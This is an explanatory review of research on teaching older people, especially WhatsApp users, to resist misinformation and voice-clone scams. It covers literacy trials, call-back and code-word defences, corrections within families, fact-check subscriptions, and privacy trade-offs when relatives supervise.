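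Two weeks later, participants judged 14 stories, 12 of them false. On average, the training made no significant difference. Supporters of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became worse at recognising false stories that favoured their party, while other participants improved. If partisan bias grows with age in India, as Ramos and Van Boven found elsewhere, lessons based on political examples may be more likely to backfire with older people, but nobody seems to have tested this.

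The null result partly reflects how well people did without training. Participants correctly identified 9.9 of the 12 false stories on average, which left little room for improvement. Because most of the stories were false, anyone who distrusted everything would have scored well. Only about one household in five had a member who qualified for the study, since participants needed their own phone, WhatsApp and six months of internet access. These requirements probably excluded many older people.

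Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, tested a much longer course with more than 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Pupils in half the villages took four 90-minute classes on false health claims over 14 weeks, with homework in between, while the others took classes in conversational English. The state government endorsed the programme, and pupils earned a certificate for completing it.

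Pupils in the villages with health classes improved by 0.32 standard deviations at judging news and deciding whether to share it. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical trained pupil did better than about 63% of the comparison group. Four months later, the effect on telling true from false was still 0.26 standard deviations, and 0.31 for political stories, which the classes had not covered.

The parents of trained pupils also became better at telling true from false, although they had not attended the lessons. Some of the homework was family discussion, which may be how the parents learned. Teaching grandchildren might help older people who would never take a course, but the researchers did not test grandparents, and the parents of teenagers are mostly middle-aged.

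In the last class, one pupil played a parent who shares a false claim at dinner and another practised responding. This was hard because children in Bihar learn not to contradict their elders, so correcting a parent takes more than recognising a false message. The programme had no overall effect on what pupils did to counter misinformation, though boys became more willing to take actions that required some sacrifice.

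### Courses for older people since 2022

Barnett and colleagues found only 16 studies that tested such training or corrections on people aged 50 and over and reported results for them. Most found some benefit. Ten studies could compare ages. Older people did better than younger ones in four of them, and did worse or improved less in the other six. The review found little evidence on people over 70.

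One of these studies tested a media literacy course on 87 older people in Spain. Many dropped out. Those who attended at least five sessions became better at recognising true headlines but improved less on false ones, and they grew more confident than their results justified. Overconfidence could be dangerous with synthetic voices, because someone who believes she can recognise a fake by ear may not check.

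None of the 16 studies was built around synthetic voices or video. Several newer projects come closer to what older WhatsApp users need, but say little about how well it works:

- MediaWise and Meta launched a ten-day course in March 2022 for Brazilians over 60, which Poynter (2022) describes. It arrived through WhatsApp, so students did not need to use a website.
- A University of Canberra team has developed, piloted and evaluated a programme to help older Australians spot misinformation, according to ALIA's *Symposium 2026* (2026), from the Australian Library and Information Association. The team gives generative AI as one reason for it.
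- *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos on older people, because few of them are in any kind of education. "Inoculation" means showing people a weak example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later.

There is even less evidence on deepfake training. Vrijdag's small trial of a game for older Dutch speakers gave only weak evidence that it works. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) tested whether people get better at spotting fake video by watching clips repeatedly and learning the right answers. Its 110 participants were aged 20 to 50, so it cannot show whether this helps a 70-year-old. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that teaches older people about cloned voices.

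### Listening for flaws, or calling back

A course on synthetic media could teach people to notice flaws such as a flat tone, an odd pause or lips that don't match the words, but these lessons go out of date. A course that taught people to listen for missing breaths would mislead them as soon as forgers added breaths. A genuine voice note may also sound odd after an app compresses it.

Practice does not seem to help much either, since experienced players of the listening game did only slightly better than beginners. Bhatti and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 studies that found people's ability to detect deepfakes too inconsistent to rely on.

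*Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older people, notes that earlier courses mostly taught surface clues such as misspellings and awkward layouts. As false messages become more polished, it argues, older people need to learn how persuasive arguments work. That knowledge should stay useful for longer, since someone posing as a heart specialist will still need to sound authoritative, frighten people and appear to have evidence. But a real specialist with an urgent warning does some of the same things, so recognizing these tactics isn't enough to show that a message is false.

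Other methods do not depend on how a recording sounds. An older woman whose grandson seems to be asking for money can hang up and call the number she has always used for him. Fraudsters can make his number appear on her screen, but normally they cannot answer a call she makes to it. An ordinary phone call is safer than a reply on WhatsApp, because a thief who has taken over his account would receive the reply.

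| Method | Cloned grandson asks for money | Relative forwards the fake heart specialist | If cloning improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look or listen for flaws | Unreliable | Unreliable | Gets worse |
| Search the web or a fact-checking site | Finds nothing, as the message is new | Works once someone has checked the claim | Little change |
| Call back on a known number | Works if he answers | Does not apply | No change |
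| Ask for a family code word | Works if both remember it | Does not apply | No change |
| Ask a doctor or pharmacist | Does not apply | Works even if the voice is real | No change |

Calling back and asking a pharmacist both work without anyone having to decide whether the voice is synthetic. Asking a pharmacist also helps when a real doctor gives bad advice, a case the Deepfakes Analysis Unit could not settle.

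These methods still fail if people don't use them, and someone who is sure she recognises her grandson has no reason to check. A fixed rule may therefore work better than a skill. A family could agree that nobody sends money because of a call or voice note, however convincing, without calling back, and that nobody changes their medicine because of a forwarded message. She then doesn't have to be suspicious before she checks, and a genuine grandson has no reason to feel insulted, because the rule applies to everyone. This argument is based on how the frauds work, as no trial has compared such rules with lessons about flaws.

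Many older people already check claims against sources they trust. In *Navigating online misinformation*, Ghenai, Wang and Moffatt (2026) surveyed 210 people aged 60 and over in January 2021 about Covid-19 information. To verify what they read, 87% relied on trusted sources and 39% checked several sites. Few knew of or used the tools that platforms provide. The participants came from an online survey panel, so they were more comfortable with the internet than many people their age. Still, a course would have less to teach if it started from the sources people already trust rather than from detection software.

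### Whether training makes people distrust genuine recordings

Training can improve people's scores at spotting false messages just by making them more suspicious. Moore and Hancock cite a trial in the United States and India in which tips made people more likely to reject both false and true news. Their own students avoided this, possibly because most of them looked the headlines up. Barnett and colleagues describe similar side effects in older people, such as engaging less with true information as well as false after reminders to think about accuracy.

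Increased scepticism of true news may not last. Moore and Hancock cite another study in which training made people more sceptical of both true and false news, but a week later only the increased scepticism of false news remained.

The danger is probably greater for recordings, since Müller and Choong's players already did worse on real speech than on most kinds of fake. Nobody seems to have measured whether lessons on voice clones make older people dismiss genuine voice notes. A woman who has learned to trust her ear may leave her real grandson without help if she mistakes him for a clone, but if she has learned to call back, the mistake only leads to one phone call.

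People who protect themselves by avoiding contact can also miss messages they need. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025), many participants aged 70 to 94 had followed younger relatives' advice not to answer unknown callers, and some then missed time-sensitive medical notifications. A course that tells people to ignore unknown callers should also tell them to check their voicemail.

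### Corrections from people one knows

An older person who has never taken a course may still see a correction if someone in the family group posts one. Who sends it seems to matter. In experiments with WhatsApp users in India and Pakistan, Pasquetto and colleagues found that people were more willing to pass on a fact-check from someone close to them or someone who shared their politics. A relative's correction can therefore benefit from the same closeness that makes a nephew's fake voice note persuasive.

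Amar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Badrinathan and Chauchard in which corrections from other users reduced belief in false claims in India. But the participants were urban, English-speaking internet users, and Amar and colleagues doubt that results from such samples apply to poorer or less connected people. Barnett and colleagues report that in some German and British experiments, older people believed a health myth more strongly after reading the correction. In a Dutch experiment, corrections from well-known scientists increased older people's rejection of vaccine myths when combined with accurate information and a message about what most people do.

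A correction also has to explain what is wrong. In an Australian experiment that Barnett and colleagues describe, detailed explanations worked better than bare statements that a claim was false, but after three weeks people aged 65 and over had kept their corrected beliefs less well than those aged 50 to 64. A cousin who writes only "fake!" under the heart specialist's recording may achieve little. She would probably do better to write that the specialist has denied making it and that stopping the tablets suddenly can be dangerous. She may have to repeat the correction when the recording returns the next month.

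### Why relatives keep quiet

Members of the chats that Garimella and colleagues collected in India, Indonesia and Colombia almost never challenged a false claim. *Covid Vaccines and Online Personal Messaging* (2022) helps to explain why. Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall drew on interviews with 102 people who roughly reflect the British population, and found a strong norm of avoiding conflict on messaging apps. Some people found conflict easier to avoid there than in person, presumably because they can leave a message unanswered.

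People's reasons for not correcting others varied by chat. Among close family and friends, they did not want to damage relationships. In larger groups of colleagues or school parents, they worried about causing a row and about not knowing enough to win an argument. Some also thought that correcting people was appropriate in public debate but not in a private chat.

When nobody challenges a claim in a family chat, other members can take the silence as agreement. If eight people see the heart specialist's recording and none objects, the aunt may reasonably conclude that they all accept it, even if five of them think it is nonsense. Open confrontation can also fail. Chadwick and colleagues found that after an argument some people left the conversation, and the group then treated vaccines as a forbidden subject.

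Some interviewees got round this by raising doubts in a one-to-one message or a smaller group. A niece who writes privately to her aunt spares her the embarrassment, but the rest of the group does not see the correction. Chadwick and colleagues suggest that people discuss a claim privately first and then return to the larger group together, so that nobody has to object alone. This is a sensible inference from the interviews, but the researchers did not test it. The interviews were also about Covid vaccines, which were unusually divisive. A cloned voice may be easier to bring up, because the blame falls on the stranger who faked it rather than on the aunt who shared it.

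Groups can also agree on rules before anything goes wrong. In *New Study*, Chadwick summarises the accounts of 33 of the interviewees who described such rules. In small family groups, a rule lets people object to a type of message without attacking the person who sent it. In larger groups, it saves them from repeating the same argument. But members of these larger groups sometimes left enforcement to others and paid less attention themselves. A rule such as "say where a recording comes from before you forward it" would suit voice notes, which seldom show their source.

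### Fact-checks and news by subscription

If relatives are reluctant to correct one another, an organisation can send corrections directly to people who ask for them. In Zimbabwe, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with a civil society organisation that already sent a newsletter over WhatsApp, and randomly varied when subscribers received messages about Covid-19. The messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations and cut potentially harmful behaviour, such as ignoring lockdown rules, by 30 percentage points. The effect on behaviour is very large for a short message. It may depend on subscribers' existing trust in the organisation and on how little reliable information there was in the first weeks of the pandemic.

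In South Africa, Bowles and colleagues (2025) encouraged people to follow fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, either as short texts or as podcasts. People remembered the fact-checks and became better at recognising false claims that were new to them, particularly if they had received the short texts. People can take in a two-line text at a glance but have to sit through a podcast, though podcasts may suit those who find reading difficult.

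A trial in Brazil was less encouraging. Mont'Alverne, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos (2026), in *Do WhatsApp news channels help users navigate the information environment?*, asked 601 people in late 2024 to subscribe to a WhatsApp channel, a one-way broadcast, run by Globo, the largest media group in Latin America. Some participants followed regional news and others fact-checks. Neither their belief in false claims nor their trust in the media changed, but they felt less worn out by the news and engaged with it more on WhatsApp.

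Even if the researchers had split these people into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. They would probably have detected a benefit as large as that of the Bihar classes, but might have missed a smaller one. Participants followed the channel for weeks, compared with six months in South Africa. The trials' results are therefore compatible if subscribing to fact-checks helps people who keep reading them for a long time. The abstract gives no results by age, and older people who do not already follow the news may be the least likely to subscribe.

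None of these services needs access to private chats, but a newsletter's sender learns each subscriber's phone number, and WhatsApp can tell who follows a channel, which may reveal something about a person's politics or health. Taking a course through WhatsApp can expose the same kinds of information.

### What older people ask of their grandchildren

LaRubbio and colleagues held six focus groups in early 2025 with 37 residents of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. They explained how a scammer can clone a grandchild's voice, then asked participants how they would protect themselves. Some could not believe they would fall for it. Others, especially those who had lost money to scams before, were frightened.

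Most of their methods relied on younger relatives. Many said they would call a family member to check, although some pointed out that this fails when nobody picks up. Many had already agreed on a code word with their families. When a scammer recently called one woman claiming to be her grandson, she told him "I have three grandsons, so which one are you?" and he hung up.

Relatives should agree on a code word face to face, because anyone who takes over one member's account could search the family group for it. A question is easier to remember, but if the answer is a pet's name or a birthday, a forger may find it on social media. LaRubbio and colleagues add that an older person has to suspect a call before she asks for the word, and that suspicion becomes less likely as voice clones improve. This is another reason to ask every time a caller mentions money.

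The focus groups recorded what people said they would do just after being warned about the scam. The participants also lived near neighbours and staff, and many had grandchildren who gave them advice. Someone who lives alone and has no close family cannot use most of these methods, and may be the person a friendly stranger approaches.

LaRubbio and colleagues want schools to teach children to set up code words with their grandparents, partly because the children are victims too when a scammer uses their voices. In Bihar, lessons for pupils also reached their parents, which makes the idea more plausible. LaRubbio's team acknowledges that helping relatives with technology can strain a family, and has not yet asked young people how they feel about taking this on.

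### When help becomes supervision

A grandmother can ask her grandson "is this really you?" without revealing anything about her private life. If she forwards him a doubtful voice note, he sees only the message she chose to send. This is much like using a tipline, with a quicker reply, but she might prefer to ask a stranger about a recording that concerns her own illness.

Worried relatives may want more than that. WhatsApp lets users link their account to other devices, so a son who borrows his mother's phone for a minute can link his own computer and read all her chats, including what her friends write, without her friends knowing. She could find the linked computer in the app's settings, but only if she knew to look there. No company or government learns anything from this, and encryption doesn't prevent it, because the app treats his computer as hers.

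Families may feel driven to such steps when an older relative refuses to believe a warning. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) uses discussions on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba to examine what hinders families who try to intervene. It cites earlier research on relatives who unofficially handle older people's banking and on accounts designed for such helpers. A bank can alert a daughter to a large transfer without giving her control of the account, which suggests a possible compromise. A family could likewise agree that the mother will call her daughter before sending money to anyone new, but keep her messages private. The mother should agree to this while nothing is wrong, and be able to end it, because a relative with access to her phone may be the one taking her money.
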